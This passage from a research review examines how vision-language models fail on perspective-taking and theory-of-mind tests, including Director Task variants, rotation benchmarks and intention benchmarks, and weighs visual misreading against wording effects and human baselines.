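The suspicion that models use a mirror rule dates back to a 2024 study by Leonard and colleagues. Its step-by-step prompt spelled out the rule and helped GPT-4o only when the person faced the camera. The study also tested a few people, who took longest at 180 degrees, as expected if people mentally rotate the scene. GPT-4o with the prompt did worse at smaller angles, so it was probably solving the task in another way.

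The study used only two pictures for each of the eight angles in each task, and the model saw each picture ten times, so one awkward picture could spoil the score for an angle. On the Level 1 question of whether the cube was in front of or behind the person, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at 45 degrees but did badly at 315 degrees, where the person is turned just as far to the other side. The researchers had no explanation for this.

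A follow-up, *Why Multimodal Models Struggle with Spatial Reasoning* (Leonard, Woodard and Murray, 2025), used the Level 1 questions as a perceptual control, since these also depend on which way the person faces. It reports that GPT-4o answered them perfectly but still failed at Level 2 from about 90 degrees. But the same version of GPT-4o had done badly at two of the eight angles in the earlier study, and the follow-up does not explain the difference.

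The follow-up also tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, which failed in much the same way. It then compared the model's internal activations with brain scans of one person watching videos of everyday actions. The activations predicted activity in the brain's spatial pathway about as well as in its object-recognition pathway. Leonard and colleagues suggest that the model contains spatial information it makes little use of. The videos did not involve perspective taking, so this evidence is indirect at best.

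Leonard and Murray looked for the information more directly in 2026. On the original pictures, LLaVA answered every left–right question correctly when the person's view was close to the camera's and every one incorrectly when it was not. Yet some units inside the model responded differently to the two kinds of picture, and their activity changed smoothly as the person turned. The model apparently encoded some information about the person's direction but did not use it, which would be a readout failure. The finding is only suggestive, because about one in twenty units would pass the threshold they used by chance.

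### A similar dip with no other viewer

A model could also do badly at the middle angles because it has trouble seeing things lying on their side. A 6 that has fallen to the right looks much like a 9 that has fallen to the left. To say which one the person sees, a model has to tell whether the person is facing left or right, and it will choose the wrong number if it confuses the two directions.

Models confuse such directions. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated ordinary photographs and asked models to pick the amount of rotation from four options.

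| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |

The scores for o3 peak at 0 and 180 degrees and dip in between, as they did in the Rotating Figure Task, but this task doesn't require working out what anyone in the picture sees. A model that can tell a photograph is on its side, but not which way it has turned, would score about 50% at 90 and 270 degrees. GPT-4o mistook most clockwise quarter-turns for anticlockwise ones. GPT-5, which is newer than any model Prunty and colleagues tested, has the same weakness.

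Models also have trouble with single characters. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised only 5% of the pairs in which one printed letter was a copy of the other rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. Commercial models did better but still failed often.

The Level 1 results also hint that the models' errors come partly from seeing. GPT-4o and o4-mini did worse when the person faced right than when the person faced left. Working out what someone can see should be equally hard in both directions, so the difference more likely comes from how the models read the picture.

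Misreading the person's direction cannot explain all the errors, though. At the middle angles, o4-mini got about 18% of the Level 1 questions and about 35% of the left–right questions wrong. If it misread the direction equally often in both, misreading would account for about half of its left–right errors. It got around 70% of the symbol questions wrong at those angles. The rest of those errors could come from failing to recognise sideways symbols or failing to rotate them, and the controls do not separate the two. Wang and colleagues found the same failure with typed text, so at least some models have trouble with the rotation itself.

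A written version of the task that gave the person's direction and the symbol's tilt in degrees would show how much of the dip remains without a picture. Prunty and colleagues made a written version of their other task, but not of this one.

### The Director Task on a grid

As in the human Director Task, the model faces a 4 × 4 grid of objects, and the director stands behind the grid. Some cells have an opaque back, shown as a dark background, which hides their contents from the director. The model answers by naming a cell, such as C2.

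In one example, the director asks for the rightmost blue, non-striped item of clothing "from my point of view". Four items fit, in cells A1, C3, D1 and D4, with column A on the model's left. The director's right is the model's left, but he cannot see into A1, so the answer is C3. A model that answers from its own side will pick D1 or D4, and one that reverses left and right but does not exclude the hidden cell will pick A1.

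The researchers varied the two demands separately. "Leftmost" and "rightmost" swap when the grid is viewed from the other side, but "topmost" and "bottommost" stay the same. Only some grids contain a hidden object that also fits the description. The percentages below are calculated from the regression in the paper's appendix and averaged over the picture and text versions.

| Model | Top/bottom, no hidden match | Top/bottom, hidden match | Left/right, no hidden match | Left/right, hidden match |
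|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 15% | 29% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 39% | 19% | 6% |
| o3 | 97% | 51% | 97% | 25% |

Prunty and colleagues combine results from the two kinds of wording. With a hidden match, the combined score falls from 0.97 to 0.37 for o3, from 0.66 to 0.17 for o4-mini, from 0.45 to 0.13 for GPT-4o, and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini. The last drop understates the effect of hidden objects on GPT-4o-mini, whose score fell by 43 points on top/bottom questions alone. Its 0.10 combines 63% on one wording with 1% on the other, which have an ordinary average of 32%. The combined score is lower because the regression averages log-odds, which gives very low scores a great deal of weight.

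The left and right trials include a good control, because on some of them the director said "from your point of view". On these, o4-mini found the leftmost or rightmost object 95% of the time, compared with 19% for "from my point of view". The grids were no harder to see, so nearly all of this drop must come from how the model handled the director's point of view. When the director asked for his rightmost object, the models other than o3 often made the egocentric error of picking one too far towards their own right. Some of the drop could still come from wording, because the instructions also told models to give the coordinates of their answer from their own point of view.

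The hidden objects have no equally good control. The researchers did not ask models which cells the director could see into, a check that *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) includes in a version with blocks. A model that picks a hidden object may therefore simply have overlooked the dark background.

### The same grids as text

The text version, an ASCII grid (a table made of ordinary keyboard characters), helps fill this gap. Each cell lists its object's name, properties such as colour, and a number for size, and cells the director cannot see are marked "[BLOCKED]". The model does not have to recognise objects, compare sizes by eye or notice a dark background.

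The next table leaves out the left–right questions and averages over the four models.

| Version | No hidden match | Hidden match |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 95% | 42% |
| Picture | 74% | 29% |

Scores were 21 points lower with pictures than with text when nothing relevant was hidden, and 13 points lower when something was. Averaged over both conditions, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 66% with text to 27% with pictures, GPT-4o from 48% to 29%, o4-mini from 84% to 70%, and o3 from 95% to 80%. All four models clearly had trouble seeing, but hidden objects lowered scores with both text and pictures. Prunty and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect a limitation in perspective taking across formats, not specifically a visual deficit.

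The 42% is strong evidence for part of this conclusion. In the text version, a model could avoid every hidden object by skipping the cells marked "[BLOCKED]", without working out anyone's line of sight. The models still got more than half of these questions wrong, and these errors can't come from misreading a picture.

### Could the models have misread the text?

A text grid is also a spatial layout, but language models receive it as a string of characters. Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, hid an X in grids of dots and asked models which quarter of the grid it was in. GPT-4o was right 80% of the time on the five smallest grid sizes and 22% on the five largest. Most errors came from misjudging the X's position, since the models usually named the quarter that matched the position they had identified.

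Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* that GPT-4.1 correctly answered 90% of questions about where objects lay in a small text grid, slightly more than when sentences described the same layout. A small Qwen model answered 40% correctly.

On the grids with hidden objects, the models scored 95% when no hidden object fit. This is the best evidence that they found the right objects and named their cells, since they could hardly have scored so high otherwise. They might still have attached "[BLOCKED]" to the wrong cell. In the paper's printed example, the word is on its own line above the object, and a reader going straight across would meet parts of other cells between the two. The models received the table in its raw form, which may differ. Asking them to list the blocked objects would have shown whether they matched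 the label to the right cells.

Similar scores in the two versions also do not prove a common cause. For example, a model might avoid every object it identifies as hidden, but miss the dark background in 60% of the picture grids and attach "[BLOCKED]" to the wrong object in 60% of the text grids. It would score about 40% in both versions, and neither kind of error would be a failure of perspective taking.

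A hidden match also divided the odds of a right answer by about 27 with text but only by about 7 with pictures, a significant difference in the regression. If overlooked dark backgrounds were the main cause, the effect should have been larger with pictures. But the models were already making other mistakes with the pictures, which may have masked some of the effect.

The paper reports only averages, but since every grid exists in both versions, the researchers could compare o3's answers grid by grid. If o3 picks the hidden object in both the text and the picture, the two errors probably have the same cause. If it avoids the hidden object in the text but picks it in the picture, it probably overlooked the dark background or failed to use it.

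An intermediate version, a picture with "BLOCKED" printed in the closed cells, would also help. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) suggests that the printed words could make a large difference. In its tests, Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to copy out pictures of 15 × 15 grids, and all three located written symbols far better than filled squares. Printing text inside the squares recovered most of the loss for Claude and Gemini, but not for ChatGPT.

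Tests without pictures suggest that the change of viewpoint causes some of the difficulty. In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) gave models a route as a list of coordinates and asked for directions. GPT-4o got 89% of the routes right when "left" always meant the same direction on the grid, but 67% when left and right depended on which way the traveller was facing. Gemini 3 Pro got every route right in both conditions. A newer model might therefore do much better on the left–right questions in the text version of the Director Task. If it did but still failed with the pictures, problems with seeing would be a more likely cause of its errors than of the errors made by the four models that Prunty and colleagues tested.

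## The Director Task with blocks: when the wording of the question changes the answer

The grid puzzle that Prunty and colleagues used had no control question about what the director can see. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (August 2026) asked nine models that question about simpler pictures. Each picture shows three coloured blocks of different sizes on a table. A director faces the model from the far side, and an upright barrier hides one block from the director.

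The director asks for the largest or the smallest block, but the block that best fits that description is always one that the model can see and the director can't. If the barrier hides the largest block from the director, the director must mean the larger of the other two.

### What the models reported and what they moved

The models answered three separate prompts about each of 12 scenes. One asked which blocks the director can see, one asked which block to move, and one asked both questions in that order. The models answered each prompt three times without reasoning step by step, and the researchers scored the majority result. The table gives the number of scenes out of 12.

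| Model | Reports the director's view correctly | Moves the right block | Moves the hidden block | Moves the right block in the combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
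| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 6 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Average | 71.3% | 12.0% | 77.8% | 59.3% |

Seven of the nine models never moved the right block when asked only for the move. A model guessing once per scene would get all 12 wrong with probability (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With three guesses per scene, a majority must be right for the scene to count as correct, which raises the probability to about 2.7%. That is still too low for bad luck to explain seven scores of zero, though it might explain one.

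The correct reports make it hard to attribute the wrong choices to the pictures. GPT-5.4 described the director's view correctly in 10 of 12 scenes and chose the hidden block in all 12, so it did both in 10. Adding up the minimum possible overlap for each of the nine models shows that in at least 53 of 108 cases (49%), a model correctly described what the director saw and still chose the block that the director could not see.

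The evidence is weaker for some models. A model that recognized that the barrier hid one block, but picked the block at random, would report the view correctly in four scenes on average. Kimi K2.6 was correct in five scenes and Qwen3.5-Plus in six, so these two may often have misidentified what the barrier hid.

### Controls in which the barrier hides nothing

The models might also have misjudged the sizes of the blocks or misunderstood the request. To check, the researchers made two more versions of the scenes, one without the barrier and one with the director moved to the model's side of the table, where the barrier didn't block the director's view. They tested seven of the models, leaving out Kimi and Qwen because those two responded too slowly. All seven chose the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes in each version, so the researchers concluded that the low scores in the main test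 came from a failure to take the director's perspective.

But in both versions, the right block is also the one that fits the description from the model's own view, so a model that ignored the director and the barrier would still answer correctly. The controls show that the models could compare sizes and understood a request such as "move the largest block", but only the question about what the director sees tests whether they took the barrier into account.

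A model may answer that question correctly without working out the director's line of sight. When the director stood on Claude Opus 4.7's side of the table, the model listed the visible blocks correctly in 7 of 12 scenes, compared with all 12 when there was no barrier. It apparently assumed that a barrier hides something wherever the director stands, which leads to the right answer in the main test.

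A further control could keep the barrier and the director in place and give the model a rule that excludes the same block without mentioning anyone's view. If the model followed the rule but still moved the hidden block for the director, this would show that it can leave that block out when given a rule. Psychologists have used this kind of control with people.

### How often people make the same mistake

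Other experiments have found higher error rates than the 20% to 23% that Keysar and colleagues measured in adults, especially in children. *Perspective taking in children and adults* (Epley, Morewedge and Keysar, 2004) found that children, who were six years old on average, reached for the object the director couldn't see in 52% of trials, and adults did so in 24%. The researchers argue that adults start from their own view as much as children do but are better at correcting themselves.

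Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010), in *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence*, gave a computer version of the Director Task to 177 girls and women aged 7 to 27. *Cross-Task Dissociation* reports their results as the gap between the share of correct answers about the director's view and the share of correct moves. The gap was 72 percentage points for the youngest group (ages 7 to 9), 59 for ages 14 to 17, and 44 for adults. The nine models had an average gap of 59 points.

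The gap is a poor way to compare models with people, because a model can narrow it by doing worse on the first question. Kimi never moved the right block, yet its gap was 42 points, about the same as the adults', because it misreported the director's view more often. The share of hidden objects chosen is easier to interpret, and the models' 77.8% is well above the 52% for six-year-olds. However, the tasks differed, since people had real or pictured shelves with many objects and the models had three blocks.

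*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* cites two studies finding that adults also do worse with a director than with a rule that excludes the same objects. So part of their difficulty comes from applying the director's view, not only from ignoring objects they can see.

### Adding one question to the prompt

Many tests of theory of mind ask a model to report another person's view and then act on it in the same reply. If the report is right and the action wrong, researchers conclude that the model failed to use what it knew. That conclusion assumes that asking for the report does not change the action. *Asking What a Director Sees*, published in October 2026 by Guo, Ren and colleagues, tests this assumption, which researchers usually take for granted.

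Guo and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the August study, created 160 scenes with three or four numbered cubes. A barrier always hides the largest one from the director, who says "move the largest block". In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that the director can see a block only when nothing stands between them, and that the model can see every block. They then ask which blocks the director can see and which number the model will move.

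In other versions, the researchers changed only one part of the prompt. For example, they left out the question about the director's view, or asked which block the director means instead of which one the model will move. They tested ten models, though not every model on every version, and the models reasoned before answering. Nearly all gave five replies per scene, or 800 per version. The table shows how often the models chose the hidden block.

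| Model | Asked only what it will move | Also asked what the director sees | Asked what the director sees and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 3.5% |
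| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | – |

For the six GPT models in the table, adding the question about the director's view raised the share of hidden-block choices by 12 to 88 percentage points. Without that question, GPT-5.6 Terra moved the right block in 91% of replies. With it, the model moved the right block only 6% of the time, even though it reported the director's view correctly about 92% of the time. Asking both questions, as the usual test does, could therefore give the misleading impression of a severe failure to use another person's view.

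A seventh GPT model, GPT-6 Astra, was the most capable one tested and answered only prompts that included the extra question. It made the error of choosing the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

### Ruling out simpler causes

The extra question might have harmed performance just by giving the models more to do. To check this, Guo and colleagues had five of the GPT models say how many blocks were on the table instead of which ones the director could see. This changed the share of hidden-block choices by at most 5.4 percentage points.

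When the models were asked what the director means, the extra question about the director's view raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points. This counts against the explanation that the question drew attention to the hidden block, which should have raised those choices with either wording. The models also reported the director's view about equally accurately with either wording, so they could still identify it when asked to move a block.

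The effect did not depend on the models reporting the director's view before choosing a block. In three GPT models, hidden-block choices still rose by 19 to 63 points when the question about the director's view came after the request, and by 28 to 95 points when it came in a separate first message. Telling the models which blocks the director could see, instead of asking them, raised hidden-block choices in only one of the four models tested, by about 21 points.

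The answer key is also reasonably reliable. A small block near the director can look larger to them than a big one further away, so "the largest block" could mean the one that looks largest to the director. This ambiguity affects 19 of the 160 scenes, and leaving them out did not change the main results.

### A different reading of the request

Guo and colleagues think the extra question changes how the models interpret the request. They compare this to a finding from survey research that people who have just answered a question about their relationship may leave it out when asked about their life as a whole, because they have already covered it. Similarly, a model that has answered a question about the director's view may interpret "which number will you move?" as a question about its own view, in which the largest block is the one hidden from the director.

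If this is right, a question that mentions the director's wishes should reduce the error. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" lowered hidden-block choices by 12 to 76 points in the six GPT models. Asking "Which number is on the block that you will move?" raised them by 4 to 31 points in four of the models. Even with the first rewording, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the hidden block in 44% of replies and GPT-6 Luna in 63%.

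Qwen3.8-27B provides more direct evidence than the GPT models because it returns the reasoning it writes before answering, while theirs was not available. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra classify this reasoning by the rule Qwen used to choose a block. Two people who did not know the hypothesis also classified a sample of 36 texts from the two models that return their reasoning. One agreed with GPT-6 Astra on all 36, and the other on 34.

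Qwen took "the largest block" to mean the largest in its own view in 12% of replies without the extra question and 39% of replies with it. According to one text, the phrase "likely means the largest among all blocks". When the researchers asked what the director means, only one reply in 800 used this reading.

Qwen's reasoning also shows that the same wrong choice can have different causes. With the extra question, Qwen chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of these cases it had written that the director could not see that block. Without the question, it chose the hidden block 199 times. In 114 of those cases it wrote incorrectly that the director could see the block, and in most of the rest it did not mention whether the director could see it. Adding the question reduced errors about what the director could see, but Qwen more often chose a block after writing that the director could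 not see it.

A model's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer, as with the models that misdescribed geometry diagrams. Some of Qwen's results also do not fit the account well. Asking about the director's view in a separate first message made Qwen choose hidden blocks less often, but made the GPT models choose them more often.

A model might also choose the hidden block because it assumes the director knows about it, perhaps from having set up the table. To test this, the researchers asked which blocks the director knows are there. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna often answered that the director did not know about the hidden block, but still chose it in 36% to 47% of those replies. For these three models, assuming that the director knows about the block cannot explain the choice. The test was inconclusive for the other three.

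### Is the model's reading a mistake?

Choosing the hidden block is sometimes a sensible response to such a request. If a manager asks an archivist for the oldest file on a case, she probably wants the oldest one there is, even if she has never seen it. "The largest block" can likewise mean the largest one there is, including any the speaker can't see. Participants in the original Director Task had less reason to read it that way, because the director guided them from a photograph in which the same slots were blocked. This made it clear that only objects both people could see were part of the game. The October prompt did not include this information.

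On the other hand, working out what a speaker means is part of theory of mind. A person just asked what the director can see might take the question as a hint to consider the director's view. A model that sets that view aside because of the question may have misjudged what the questioner wants, even though it can identify exactly what the director sees. Guo and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows whether the same question would mislead them.

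In either case, the error does not show that the model is unable to act on another person's view. Five of the six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies when the prompt did not ask about the director's view, so they could act on what the director saw. Adding one question about that view stopped most of them from doing so reliably.

### Telling the model what the director knows

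Guo and colleagues also tried to remove the ambiguity by keeping the question about the view and adding a sentence saying that the director does not know about the blocks they cannot see, and so refers only to blocks they can see. The share of replies that reported the view correctly but chose a hidden block had ranged from 11% to 83% across the six GPT models. With the added sentence, it fell below 1% in every model tested.

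Given this sentence, the model no longer has to work out that people don't usually ask for things they don't know about, so the result cannot show that the models would reach that conclusion themselves. The better evidence is that, when the prompt did not ask about the view, most of the GPT models avoided the hidden block without the sentence.

Even with the added sentence, the six GPT models chose the right block in only 53% to 96% of replies. When they chose wrong, they usually chose a visible block with the largest number painted on it. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 44% of replies, apparently because it took "largest" to refer to the numbers. This second misunderstanding had nothing to do with the director, and letters on the blocks would have prevented it.

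Some wording effects are hard to interpret. Adding an irrelevant sentence saying that a computer program had drawn the picture reduced the rate at which GPT-6 Luna both reported correctly and chose a hidden block by 13 points, but made no clear difference to GPT-5.6 Luna. Researchers who reword a prompt should also test adding a neutral sentence, because a small improvement may not come from the new meaning.

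### A model that misjudged the barrier

Muse Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, chose the hidden block about a fifth of the time whether or not the prompt also asked about the director's view. When asked, it reported the view correctly in only 65% of replies. It chose the hidden block 163 times with this extra question, and in 160 of those replies its reasoning described the block as visible to the director.

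The sentence about what the director knows hardly helped. Muse Glimmer still chose the hidden block in 18% of replies, and in each of those replies it listed that block among those the director could see. Its choice was reasonable given that list, so the error must have been in reading the picture or in working out what the barrier blocked, which rewording the request could not correct.

So the same final answer came from misunderstanding the request in some models and from misjudging a barrier in another. The correct reports, reworded requests and written reasoning distinguished the two causes.

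### Why asking helped in August and hurt in October

Overall, the models in August moved the correct block far more often when first asked about the director's view. Gemini 3.5 Flash moved it in 12 scenes, up from 0, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. GPT-5.4 also reported the view correctly in only 3 scenes when asked both questions together, compared with 10 when asked about the view alone. Its wrong moves in the combined prompt may therefore be partly due to wrong reports of the view.

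Both studies tested GPT-5.5, which makes their results easier to compare. After a question about the director's view, the model moved the correct block in 83% of the August scenes and 80% of the October replies. Without that question, it moved the correct block in none of the August scenes but in 93% of the October replies.

Guo and colleagues list differences in the scenes, labels and wording, and say that their data cannot show which of them matters. Step-by-step reasoning may be another factor. The models in August had to answer without it, so a question about the director's view gave them a chance to write down a fact they could then use. The models in October reasoned before they answered, so they may have had less to gain from the question. The October prompt also explained when the director could see a block, even in the version without the question.

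Running the August scenes with and without reasoning, and with the October wording, would help separate these explanations. Until someone does, the August score of 12.0% is hard to interpret. Asking about the view cannot have caused it, because the models answered that question in a separate call. But the researchers did not test whether rewording the request or stating what the director knew would have raised the score.

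### Instructions matter for people too

Adults are also sensitive to how experimenters explain the Director Task. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric*, gave 68 adults the same explanation, including that the director did not know about the objects in the blocked slots and could not ask for them. Half then saw a worked example in which the experimenter pointed to the shortest torch on the shelf, explained that the director could not mean it because she could not see it, and pointed to the one she must mean. The others heard only that they would have to consider her perspective.

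Participants who had seen the example chose the hidden object in 5.5% of test trials, compared with 55.8% for those who had not. In a second experiment with 100 adults, Wang and colleagues split the example into two parts. Explaining which object the director must mean significantly reduced the errors, but warning participants not to choose the hidden object had no significant effect on its own.

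Wang and colleagues argue that the example did more than clarify the instructions. If misunderstanding had caused all the errors, they say, people who had seen the example should have made none after their first correct answer, but they still made some. These later errors show that misunderstanding was not the only cause, but clearer instructions could still account for much of the large improvement.

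Adding a sentence that stated what the director knew and referred to nearly eliminated one kind of error in the models. The adults who were not given the example had heard much the same thing, yet they still chose the hidden object 55.8% of the time. They had only a few seconds to respond to each spoken instruction and had to search a shelf with 16 slots, so their errors may have had more to do with haste or distraction. Nobody would conclude from this error rate that adults cannot understand what another person sees.

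### Can a correct move show theory of mind?

People may make the correct move without thinking about the director's mind. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, argues that they can do well by attending only to the open slots. She also points out that people often talk about things they cannot see, so someone who considers a hidden object has not necessarily failed to think about the speaker. She cites an experiment in which adults did about as well when a camera took the director's place.

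To test her argument, she had 21 pairs of students play a version on two computers. Each follower saw four pictures, one of them on a grey background, and believed that the director could not see that one. Halfway through, the program secretly began to show it to the director. Suppose the follower saw an orange fish on a plain background and a blue fish on the grey one. The director now saw both and would ask for "the orange fish". A follower who was thinking about the director's view might wonder why the director had mentioned the colour.

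Sixteen of the 21 followers suspected that the director could sometimes see the grey square. Four others noticed nothing unusual and said they had tried to ignore that square. All the followers always clicked on the correct picture, so their accuracy did not show who had been thinking about the director. Rubio-Fernández concludes that a standard Director Task cannot distinguish someone who follows the director's perspective from someone who just ignores part of the display. Her evidence for the second strategy is limited, because only four people reported it and their eye movements were too few to analyse reliably.

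Her objection applies to models that do well. Gemini 3.0 Pro's 12 correct moves and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect record show that both avoided the hidden block, but a rule such as "leave out whatever the barrier screens off" would produce the same answers. In a test like hers, the director could ask for "the red block" when the only other block of that size is blue and supposedly hidden, and the researchers could then ask the model whether the director seems to know about the blue one. A model that only leaves out the hidden block when choosing would have no reason to notice that the word "red" suggests the director does know.

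## Intentions read from pictures and from moving triangles

Visual errors usually lower a model's score on a perspective-taking test. On questions about intentions, the score can also be too high, because the model may guess the intention from the setting or the wording of the answers.

### High scores on intentions, low scores on views

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, gave 37 models two sets of questions. IntentBench has 100 questions about people's intentions, many of them in ambiguous everyday scenes. PerspectBench has 241 questions adapted from Jean Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child looks at a model landscape and picks the photograph showing how it looks to someone in another place. PerspectBench replaces the mountains with three or four cans and the other person with a doll.

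All 37 models scored above the 25% chance level on IntentBench, and some of the best, including GPT-4o, scored close to people. Larger models tended to do better. On PerspectBench, no model scored above the 29% chance level. A line fitted to the PerspectBench scores starts at about 14% and falls slightly as models get larger, so a typical model scored about half the chance level.

Because the models scored below chance, Gao and colleagues largely dismissed the possibility that they had misread the pictures, and concluded that the models are "egocentric — but not blind". But the models may have misjudged where the doll was. The researchers also report only the share of right answers, so it is unclear how many wrong answers matched the camera's view.

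They acknowledge that the two benchmarks differ in more than the ability they test. Everyday scenes probably resemble the models' training data more than bare arrangements of cans do. *Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* reduces this difference by building questions about several abilities from one real-world image. Across 61 models, Level 2 perspective taking was again the exception to the pattern the researchers expected from human development.

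Questions about the same image can differ in how much they depend on it. Suppose a picture shows a woman tilting a watering can over a plant, and the question is what she intends to do. A model that recognises the can and the plant will answer correctly without considering what she sees or believes. If the other options are that she wants to paint the pot or eat the leaves, the model may not need the picture. Gao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can infer intentions from associations like the one between a watering can and a plant. Running IntentBench without the pictures would show how often models can answer without them, but the published results do not include such a run.

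### Right answers without the picture

de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*, did make this check on a different benchmark that is also called IntentBench. It has 2,689 questions about 633 videos of people. The researchers gave four small language models only the questions and answer options from its largest part. All four picked the right answer to 616 of the 2,356 questions. If they had been guessing independently, they would all have been right on fewer than 20.

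The researchers then removed those 616 questions and others that were broken, including one whose answer key was "N/A (Wrong video clip)". On the rest, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 63.2% with video and sound and 46.9% with only the question and options. Guessing would score about 28%, so more than half of the model's advantage over guessing remained without the video and sound.

De Vries and colleagues also trained one model to answer from the videos and another to answer from captions that a separate system had generated without access to the questions. The two models did about equally well. Either the questions seldom depended on details that a general caption leaves out, such as a brief glance, or the video model failed to use those details.

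Wording can help a model in subtler ways. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,095 questions about pictures from many cultures. The best model scored 93.88%, but the researchers warn that models may prefer answers that describe people positively, whatever the picture shows. Scores on false-belief questions ranged from 19% to 83%.

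Open-ended questions remove the clues in multiple-choice options, but the setting can still reveal the intention. In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025) asked four models such questions about 30 images and found that the smaller models sometimes named the right intention while relying on incorrect visual cues.

### The same questions with text, video or both

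*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares how well test-takers answer questions from video, from text, and from both. The 134 videos, made in a household simulator, show a person looking for something. The text describes the rooms and the person's actions. The test has 600 two-option questions about what the person wants or believes.

In one type of question, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that contains crisps, a remote control and a bottle of wine. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one in the cabinet? The better answer is yes, because she is about to look there, although she is mistaken. In another type, the person opens a container and closes it without taking anything, which suggests they want something that is not in it.

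The table compares people with GPT-4, which received only text, and GPT-4V, a version that also accepts images.

| Questions | Test-taker | Text and video | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | People | 93.0% | 82.5% | 68.9% |
| All | GPT-4V or GPT-4 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 46.0% |
| True belief | People | 95.8% | 96.0% | 69.1% |
| True belief | GPT-4V or GPT-4 | 94.0% | 97.0% | 64.0% |
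| False belief | People | 96.7% | 95.8% | 64.3% |
| False belief | GPT-4V or GPT-4 | 13.0% | 12.0% | 34.0% |
| Goal after closing a container | People | 83.3% | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Goal after closing a container | GPT-4V or GPT-4 | 4.0% | 2.7% | 48.0% |

With the text, the models did almost perfectly when the person's belief was true and very badly when it was false. This pattern shows that they were not guessing, even though their overall scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues think the models confused what the person believes with what is really in the container.

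GPT-4 made the same mistakes without any video, so misreading the video cannot explain them. The written description even seems to have caused some of them. It lists what is in the containers, and GPT-4V scored much higher on false beliefs and closed containers when it had only the video, though still no better than chance. People answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly from the text, so the answer key is probably sound.

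The text-only condition does not test for clues in the questions themselves, because it includes a full account of the scene. In both short-term belief types, including the one with Jennifer, the right answer is always that the person thinks the object is there, while in the third belief type it is always that they think it isn't. A model that always chose "thinks it is there" would score 67% on the belief questions without any text or video, more than GPT-4V's 55.3% with both. GPT-4V evidently did not follow this rule, but another model might, and only a run with the questions alone would show how well the rule works.

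It is also hard to tell what the video should add. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) criticises the earlier benchmark for using text and video that each covered every aspect of the activity. Some *MuMA-ToM* questions present the first half of an event in text and the second half on video, or the reverse, so neither half is enough by itself.

### A perfect false-belief score

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with simpler videos, in which two characters move around a map with three rooms. In one version of each story, a character can see a change through an open door and has a true belief, while in the other the door is closed and the belief is false. The models got seven frames from each video. Guessing would score 50%.

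| Test-taker and input | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, video and text | 6.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 14.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o, video only | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| People, video only | 84.6% | 99.8% |

With text, GPT-4o treated nearly every character as mistaken, including those who had seen the change. If the test had included only false beliefs, it would have seemed to understand them perfectly. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the usual pattern of false-belief stories and applied it too widely. The scores resemble those of the children who heard the story about the cat and the flower. GPT-4o gave much the same answers without the video, so poor vision is not the main cause of its errors.

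With only the video, GPT-4o's two scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if it could not tell the two versions apart. It answered both versions correctly in only 5.6% of the pairs. It may have missed the state of the door or failed to understand why it mattered. GPT-4o therefore failed in different ways depending on the input, and its text-only score is a poor guide to why it failed on the video.

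### Tests on which the pictures do help

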